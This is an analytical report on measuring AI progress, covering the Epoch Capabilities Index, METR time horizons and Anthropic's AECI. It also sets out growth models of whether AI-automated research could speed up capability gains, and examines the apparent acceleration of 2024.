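According to the essay, a different curve would alter small gaps between neighbouring models but leave the overall shape of the ECI much the same. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, which contains no information about distances. The essay's more serious objection is that the method assumes every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

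School testing has a similar problem. To measure how much children learn over many years, testers join easy tests for young children to harder tests for older ones. According to the essay, the results can show growth speeding up or slowing down depending on the method, and there is little evidence for choosing one method over another. School testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many missing results.

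The alternative is to tie the index to something outside the test scores, such as effective compute or the length of tasks that models can complete. The link to effective compute depends on a constant, k, but Ho and colleagues estimated k from Llama models much weaker than those now in dispute. METR has built a scale from task length.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's formula is close to the one behind the ECI:

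probability of success = σ(α × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and h is the model's time horizon. If α is 1 and the time horizon is 60 minutes, the model succeeds on two-thirds of 30-minute tasks and one-third of two-hour tasks. Human working time replaces an estimated difficulty, so the units have a meaning that ECI points lack. METR also tests models on its full set of tasks, so far fewer scores are missing.

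Capability scores agree fairly well with METR's time horizons when the time horizons are on a logarithmic axis. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models in METR's data. They used the rest to check it and got an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

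This agreement supports using the ECI as a measure of general ability on tests, but it doesn't show that equal steps on either scale represent equal gains in ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* observes that this increase, measured in minutes, was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, compared with more than eight from one minute to 293. The data are compatible with both a straight line in doublings and a steep curve in minutes, because the two describe the same trend.

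Time horizons also saturate. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in METR's set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact. Time horizons also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a new set, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Their time horizons changed somewhat, but most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals.

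Even a precise time horizon may not predict how long a task a model can complete in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons predicted from ECI scores with records of tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times as long as the tasks that models completed at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to mark, unlike much real research. A constant 33x gap would not change the slope on a logarithmic axis, but Naam argues that the gap has been growing. If so, the benchmark scale also overstates how fast practical ability is rising.

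### Which benchmarks go in

A single capability score is useful only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and on the whole they do. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues could predict scores with an average R² of 0.81. The exceptions differ by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that, after general capability, models differed most in what it called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

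The mix of benchmarks can therefore favour some developers over others. If Epoch AI added several hard coding tests, Claude models would probably rise on the index without having changed. The mix can also favour models from some periods over others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that reasoning models appeared in 2024 at about the same time as a wave of new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the tasks those models do best. On average, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times those of earlier ones. The essay argues that this shift could account for some or all of the bend in the ECI in 2024. METR's time horizons might have the same problem, since its short tasks come from one collection and most of its longer, multi-step tasks from another. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive.

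A robustness test in the 2025 paper addresses part of this concern. Ho and colleagues randomly dropped some of the benchmarks and refitted the index, repeating this 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the average slope doesn't depend heavily on a few tests. But every selection came from the same pool, so if the pool had shifted towards reasoning tasks, each selection would have shifted too. To test the essay's explanation, researchers would need a varied set of benchmarks that stayed the same throughout and was never too easy or too hard for the models being compared.

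Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It combines its own test results with figures from developers and independent leaderboards. Developers may choose to report only their better results, so Epoch AI publishes its own results regardless of the scores.

### Noise in the scores

Different testers also get different scores for the same model, because scores depend on the prompt, the software that lets the model use tools, and how much computing power it may use for an answer. Epoch AI lists better like-for-like testing among the improvements the method still needs.

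The basic formula assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but random guessing on a test with four options per question gets 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can put the ceiling below 100% even for a perfect model. For one of the indices in its study of whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI corrected for both by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. If guessing gets 25% and the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. Without the correction, a model that had reached the ceiling would seem to have stopped improving just short of a perfect score.

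The resulting uncertainty is often as large as the difference between successive leading models. Epoch AI gives o1 an ECI of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead about three months later, is 1.9 points higher at 144.6, but its interval, from 142.6 to 147.3, overlaps with o1's.

Errors of this size matter much more for a recent slope than for a long-run one. Suppose the first and last models in a series are each two points off, in opposite directions. The slope of a line between them is then wrong by one point a year if they appeared four years apart, but by four points a year if they appeared one year apart. A slope ratio usually divides a slope from a short recent period by one from a longer earlier period, so most of its uncertainty comes from the last few models. Including more models reduces this uncertainty only if their errors are independent.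 A benchmark that favoured all the recent models would push their scores in the same direction.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's AECI uses the same method as the ECI but different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists the AECI's data as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combined these results with Epoch AI's public dataset, but few models and few benchmarks appear in both, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Because the similar names were ambiguous, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, to distinguish the AECI from the public leaderboard.

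With so few shared results, a conversion between the two indices would be unreliable for the newest models. If all the shared models scored between 130 and 150 and the estimated conversion factor were 10% too high, the error would be small within that range, but a model 30 points above it would be three points off. Giving two models the same scores on both indices wouldn't solve this. Epoch AI's mathematics index, like the general ECI, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a model that is unusually good at mathematics can still score much higher on the mathematics index.

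The relationship between the two indices may also be nonlinear. If Anthropic's benchmarks contain more coding or research tasks than the public ones, and its models have improved fastest at those tasks, the AECI would bend more sharply than the ECI for the same models. METR's slope ratio of 1.9 could be higher or lower on the public index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

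The same caution applies to converting AECI scores into time horizons. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which used the AECI to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. The rule that time horizons double about every five points comes from ECI scores, and applying it to the AECI assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability on both indices. The estimate also extends the rule well beyond about 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its measurements reliable.

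With a large private collection of benchmarks, Anthropic can test all its models under the same conditions and add harder tasks when old ones saturate, and private questions are less likely to leak into training data. But most of the benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This left the model's score with large error bars, and different reasonable selections of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Later models are even harder for outsiders to check. According to The Indian Express, the systems behind the speed-up that METR found include three unreleased models whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Until Anthropic lets outsiders run the public benchmarks on them, nobody can calculate an ECI slope that covers the same models as the 1.9 figure.

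## What growth models predict if AI speeds up research

Growth models predict how a progress curve should change under each possible cause of a speed-up. Most start from the same equation, which economists developed to explain innovation in general.

### The law of idea production

The standard law of idea production goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

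Here A is algorithmic efficiency, t is time in years and θ is a constant. E is research input, which combines the work of human researchers and AI systems with experiment compute. The exponent λ is the percentage by which discovery speeds up when research input rises by 1%, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research input adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year, so efficiency grows by a smaller percentage each year.

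Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g, which is the slope of the efficiency curve on a logarithmic axis:

g = θ · E^λ / A^β

If research input grows at a steady rate e, the numerator grows at the rate λe and the denominator at βg. When βg is smaller than λe, g rises, and when it is larger, g falls. So g settles where the two are equal:

g = (λ/β) · e

A straight line on the logarithmic axis therefore requires research input to keep growing. If λ and β are both 1 and efficiency triples every year, research input must also triple every year. If research input stopped growing, the slope would decline towards zero.

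*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that g moves halfway to its new value within months when inputs grow as fast as they have recently. New methods also take time to reach finished models, so test scores would respond somewhat later.

### One-time gains and lasting bends

Suppose a company gives all its researchers an AI assistant that doubles research input overnight but never improves. With λ and β both equal to 1, the law reduces to dA/dt = θE, so efficiency accumulates in proportion to research input. If efficiency would normally rise from 1 to 3 in a year, doubling the input raises the gain from 2 to 4, and efficiency reaches 5.

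The growth rate doubles on the first day, then falls. By the end of the year, the company is adding efficiency twice as fast as it would have without the assistant, but its efficiency is 5 instead of 3, so its growth rate is only 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 times the old one. In the long run, efficiency ends up at twice the level it would have reached without the assistant and grows at its old rate. A one-time gain in research input produces a jump in efficiency spread over a year or two.

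The trend stays steeper only if uplift (how many times more productive researchers are with AI than without it) keeps growing. If uplift multiplies research input and grows at rate u, the slope settles at (λ/β) · (e + u). In this example, uplift would have to triple every year to double the slope, reaching 9x after two years and 27x after three.

| Time since the change | Growth rate if input doubles once | Growth rate if uplift triples every year |
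|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 times the old rate | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 1.98 |

The growth rates in the two cases are equal in the middle of the first year, and by the end of that year efficiency has grown exactly 5x in both. After two years it has grown 17x in the first case and 41x in the second.

### Training compute dilutes the change

If algorithmic efficiency starts growing faster, growth in effective compute speeds up by a smaller proportion. At the assumed rates of 5x a year for training compute and 3x for efficiency, doubling the slope of efficiency on a log scale would make the slope of effective compute only 1.4 times as steep, raising it from 1.18 to 1.65 orders of magnitude a year.

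To double the total slope through efficiency alone, the efficiency slope would have to become about 3.5 times as steep. METR estimates that the slope of Anthropic's index increased by a factor of 1.9, which would require an efficiency slope about 3.2 times as steep. The ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, would require efficiency slopes 2.2 and 5.4 times as steep. These conversions assume that an index point always represents the same multiple of effective compute. They also depend on how much of the old slope came from efficiency. If efficiency had already been growing 10x a year, doubling the total slope would require an efficiency slope 2.7 times as steep.

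### When feedback sustains itself

In the examples so far, research input grew for outside reasons. If AI systems do the research, it also depends on past progress. Once they do all of it on a fixed stock of hardware, a doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, or better ones, and E becomes proportional to A. Substituting this into the law gives:

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency makes the next gain come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing. The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β, usually called the returns to research, is above or below 1. When research input grows steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast, so researchers can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input.

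Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double software efficiency. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes 75% as long as the last. Taken literally, this leads to infinite progress after eight months, though physical limits would stop it at some point.

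Eth and Davidson's best historical evidence is an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which gives a central estimate for r of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these studies leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because historical researchers had growing amounts of compute for experiments, which an AI workforce on fixed hardware would not have. Both adjustments are largely judgement, and the final range includes both accelerating progress (r above 1) and slowing progress (r below 1).

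In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same law with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These values are averages from Ho and Whitfill's earlier study of three subfields of AI. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would be more than ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. Two of the three underlying intervals for r extend below 1, and the calculation ignores limits on compute and data. It doesn't independently support the Forethought estimate, since Eth and Davidson co-wrote both works.

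Progress could be fast at first even if it later fizzled. Forethought's report calculates that if efficiency took a month to double at the moment of full automation and r were 0.7, efficiency would grow about 30x in a bit under a year, then much more slowly. Outsiders might mistake that first year for an explosion.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

No company has fully automated its research, so the condition r > 1 does not yet apply directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also covers partial automation. They ask when capabilities would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

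r × (gain in research input per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth) > 1

They set r to 1 because efficiency and research input both appear to have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5, the slope of the ECI against the natural logarithm of training compute, for the third number. The threshold for the second number is then 1/6.5, which means each additional ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive to reach it.

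For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a 4x uplift from Claude, and assumed no uplift in early 2025. Over the same period, the public Claude models gained 16 ECI points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They think 4x is very likely too high, which strengthens that conclusion.

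The conclusion depends heavily on r. The threshold is 11% if r is 1.4 and below 8% if r is 2, and even the 9% would pass the lower threshold. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year, which would put r at about 2.1 if research input still tripled. On the other hand, 6.5 may be too high, because newer models in the data had better methods as well as more compute. The Llama-based conversion of 1.2x to 1.3x in effective compute per point gives a threshold of 20% to 25%.

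An average can also hide a recent rise. If uplift grew to 2x over the first 12 points and then to 4x over the last four, each of those four would have added about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and Chan and colleagues read their result as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill, who both work at METR, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

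Feedback doesn't have to sustain itself to bend the curve. Let c be the slope of training compute, x the growth of research input from people and experiments, and s the percentage by which research input rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Research input then grows at x + s(g + c), and in the long run efficiency grows r times as fast:

g = r · (x + s(g + c))

Adding c to both sides and solving for the total slope gives:

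g + c = (r·x + c) / (1 − r·s)

Without help from AI, s is zero and the total slope is r·x + c. The feedback therefore multiplies the slope by 1/(1 − r·s), where r·s is the product that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1. At 9% per point, r·s is about 0.56, and the slope would eventually be 2.3 times as large. If the uplift were 2x instead of the reported 4x, r·s would be 0.28 and the slope would eventually be 1.4 times as large.

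So AI could cause a large acceleration without yet being in a self-sustaining loop, as long as people keep adding researchers and compute. But the figure of 2.3 is hard to believe, because at that slope uplift would have to grow more than 30-fold every year, and it would probably reach some other limit long before the curve settled. In the 1.4 case, uplift would have to triple every year.

### The dispute over bottlenecks

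Experiment compute is the limit researchers have argued about most. AI can supply enormous amounts of labour, but testing ideas still requires training models. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other, extra labour soon stops helping.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed, research input rises about 30-fold with an elasticity of 2, tenfold with an elasticity of 1, and slightly less than twofold with an elasticity of 0.5. In the last case, no amount of labour could raise it more than twofold. When the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that λ exceed β. When it is below 1, an explosion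 requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises, so quickly that human researchers alone could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They then tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had responded to changes in wages and compute prices up to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and labour can easily replace each other. But if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, the relevant price is that of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

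These results can't settle the dispute. They rest on only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. That assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute was used outside final training runs, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite.

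Eth and Davidson reply in Forethought's report that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so a company could run more of them on the same hardware. This doesn't help if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms enlarge the frontier model and the experiment in the same proportion. That objection doesn't apply to another of their replies, that AI researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller runs. OpenAI has already predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, and AI researchers might manage with even less. They could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop uninformative runs early, and concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as prompting. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, the ability to extrapolate affects whether an explosion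 happens only if it keeps improving.

At one extreme of this dispute, Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasting model that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth would then halve the rate of progress, and AI labour would have no effect. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity and accept that it is contestable. In an extension of the model that also counts labour, with a weight of one-third, doubling the growth rate of efficiency would require the uplift in labour to grow 27-fold a year, rather than threefold as in the earlier example.

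Historical data may also lead us to overestimate what researchers could do without more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress came from methods whose gains grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing, and might find methods suited to small runs if compute stopped growing.

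Training a new model can take three months or more, which limits how often AI systems can improve their successors. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30x gain could cut the next training run to a third of the time and still allow ten times as much effective compute. Chan and colleagues also mention repeatedly improving an existing model, but say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

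Work that AI cannot do may also limit the speedup. If 20% of research requires people and AI does the rest instantly, researchers who spend all their time on that 20% can work at most five times as fast as before. A fixed human share therefore caps uplift, so what would have been a lasting bend in the trend becomes a one-time jump. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in technology. This lets uplift keep growing, but the model deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks.

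AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times more efficient, and cutting its compute use to zero makes the run twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of real acceleration that ends once AI has made nearly all the improvements it can to that process. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit.

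A METR test on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, provides some direct evidence for this. AI agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour kept producing gains, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The test is weak evidence about research at a leading company, because the task is small and already heavily optimised, and the agents' curve comes from a single run.

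These limits mainly affect how long the kind of acceleration that METR reported could last, and none of them rules it out. A company that has just begun to automate its research may gain a great deal before experiments or tasks that only humans can do slow it down.

### The pattern each cause would leave

The table uses the law to compare causes of the same initial size. Training compute grows 5x a year, efficiency previously grew 3x a year, and λ and β are both 1. Each cause raises effective compute 25-fold in the first year instead of 15-fold. The numbers in brackets are index points gained, where each point is a 1.25x increase in effective compute.

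| Cause | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15x (12) | 225x (24) | 3,375x (36) |
| One new method makes training 1.67 times more efficient | 25x (14) | 375x (27) | 5,625x (39) |
| One model is 1.67 times larger than the trend, and later models keep the lead | 25x (14) | 375x (27) | 5,625x (39) |
| Research input doubles once | 25x (14) | 425x (27) | 6,625x (39) |
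| Automation makes research input grow 9x a year instead of 3x | 25x (14) | 1,025x (31) | 45,625x (48) |
| Hiring and experiments make research input grow 9x a year instead of 3x | 25x (14) | 1,025x (31) | 45,625x (48) |

After one year, every cause has added the same two points to the usual gain of twelve, and a two-point difference is within the error of a typical ECI score. After two years, the causes that produce a lasting speedup are about four points ahead of those that produce a one-time jump. Telling these two groups apart would take scores from several models, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was nearly five points wide. A new method, a larger model and a one-time doubling of research input remain indistinguishable even after three years.

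The jumps could also fade. If a new method only brought forward discoveries researchers would have made later, growth would then be slower than usual until the curve returned to its old path. The same would happen if a company trained one very large model early and then waited for its normal compute budget to catch up.

A larger bend would be easier to see, but each possible cause would have to be much larger to produce it. For effective compute to rise 1.9 times as steeply in the first year, a single method would have to make training about 11 times more efficient. A one-time rise in research input would have to be about 17-fold, or between seven- and eightfold with the higher λ that Chan and colleagues use. Those are large increases for assistants that speed up only part of the work. If METR's figure of 1.9 reflects real progress in effective compute, either AI has far more than doubled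 research input, or it isn't the only cause.

Compute records can separate some of the causes. A larger model shows up as a rise in training compute with no change in efficiency, unless its methods work better at scale. A new method shows up as one large, identifiable gain when researchers rerun old and new recipes. Automation should produce many separate improvements that arrive faster as the models get better, probably with more of them in coding and other work that is easy to check. Even these signs don't distinguish automation from a growing staff with more compute for experiments, because both raise research input, and in the law equal growth in research input produces the same curve at every date. Separating them requires knowing how many people worked on the research, how much experiment compute they had, and how much of the work AI did.

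## Changes of slope in public data since 2022

Public data can show whether the rate of progress at the worldwide frontier has changed and roughly when, but not whether the change came from a growing research staff or from automated research. The date is still useful evidence, because AI systems can't have sped up their own development before they were good enough to help with it.

### The break in April 2024

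Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and choosing the one that fit best.

The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. Epoch AI repeated the fit on randomly resampled data to check its stability, which gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

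A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two models using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend. One implies a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who initially thought the two models equally likely should put the chance of a bend at about 85%. This is decent evidence for a bend over a straight line, but Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve in this analysis.

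The frontier didn't actually climb at a steady 8.3 points a year before the break, as some of Epoch AI's scores show:

| Period | Record-setting models | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM to GPT-4 | 16.8 | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 17 |

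No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, so the slope before the break averages a fast rise and a nearly flat year. The pace after April 2024 was only about a quarter faster than the pace before GPT-4, though the early scores are too uncertain to give this comparison much weight. GLaM's interval, for example, runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but the baseline is then almost entirely the flat year.

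METR's time horizons also started rising faster in 2024, though estimates of the change vary. Epoch AI found that the slope of the time horizons on a logarithmic axis became 40% steeper in October 2024. Ho and colleagues point out that METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), identified a possible shift in 2024 from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, which would make the slope 75% steeper. With the larger set of tasks it adopted in January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024.

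The starting date explains some of the disagreement. Starting in 2023 instead of 2024 makes the doubling time almost 50% longer, because it adds the year after GPT-4, when time horizons grew little. In the METR data that Epoch AI published with its analysis, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had one of 6.6 minutes in April 2024.

### Eight curves and four measures

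In its April 2026 study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested more kinds of curve on more kinds of data. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | How the slope behaves |
|---|---|
| Global linear | Stays constant |
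| Reasoning split | Differs between reasoning and non-reasoning models, each with its own straight line |
| Piecewise linear | Stays constant or changes once |
| Log-augmented linear | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a fixed percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

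A flexible curve can match the past closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation, and repeated. It also removed observations to see whether the ranking changed. If another curve beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI counted it among the best performers too.

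On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, the best curve had separate trends for reasoning models and other models. In it, reasoning models started with a one-time jump over the others and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test may have missed a change in slope. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so they are weaker evidence about work that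 is hard to check.

### When models come out more often

A change in release schedules can look like faster progress. Suppose developers' best systems improve by a steady 12 points a year. Developers release a model every January for two years, then one every month from the third January onwards. The table gives each year's average of the best public score, first with each record carried forward until the next release, then with a straight line drawn between records.

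| Year | Record carried forward | Gain | Straight line between records | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 6 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 30 | 12 |
| 4 | 41.5 | 12 | 42 | 12 |

In the first version, the switch from annual to monthly releases makes progress seem to speed up by almost half in the third year, even though the underlying rate never changed. With annual releases, the public record is six months out of date on average, and the switch removes nearly all of that delay at once. Developers have shortened the gaps between releases. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos two months after that.

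Frequent releases also make it more likely that a noisy score will set a record. If each score has a typical error of 1.5 points, the top scorer among three equally capable models will score 1.3 points too high on average, and the top scorer among ten will score 2.3 points too high. Going from three models to ten would therefore raise the measured frontier by about a point, even if capability had not improved.

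To deal with these problems, Epoch AI built each series in four ways. One included only record-setting models, and another included the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two were daily series like those in the table. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in all four, so release schedules probably don't explain the acceleration it found.

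### False alarms

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly researchers could detect a new bend. They generated artificial models whose capabilities suddenly began to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, and artificial benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. Their detection program received only the benchmark scores. It estimated the models' capabilities, fitted two lines to the frontier, and reported a bend if the ratio of their slopes passed a threshold.

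With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the program detected a doubled slope within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did, and the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

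The program also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress has just doubled, an alarm should raise their estimate only to about 40%, even if the program never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

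They also ran the program on real data, and it placed a breakpoint in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the 2 they required for a detection. That ratio is close to Epoch AI's 1.85, but the two analyses used much the same benchmark data, so they are not independent.

### Why progress sped up in 2024

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, are the leading explanation for the 2024 bend. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecast that extended the existing trend just before then would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

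Data from OpenAI also suggest that the gains came mostly from the later stages of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training losses, which don't reflect later reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The losses may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser and tested on only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

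OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model in the o1 series, on 12 September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's breakpoint and after the end of its 90% interval. But Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, which moves the breakpoint earlier if the frontier also jumps. Suppose the slope rises from s₁ to s₂ on the same day that scores jump by J points. The new line, extended backwards, meets the old one J/(s₂ − s₁) years before that day. With Epoch AI's slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points per year, a three-point jump in September would put the breakpoint in April. An April breakpoint is therefore compatible with a change in September, especially since Epoch AI's later study found a jump.

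Even so, reasoning models can't account for all of the gains in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, almost three times that of GPT-4 Turbo two months earlier. Its October version reached 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for o1-preview. On the ECI, Gemini 1.5 Pro was already about five points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo by the end of May. Epoch AI acknowledges that its division is imperfect, because over the same few months developers also used more reinforcement learning and more computing power at the time of answering.

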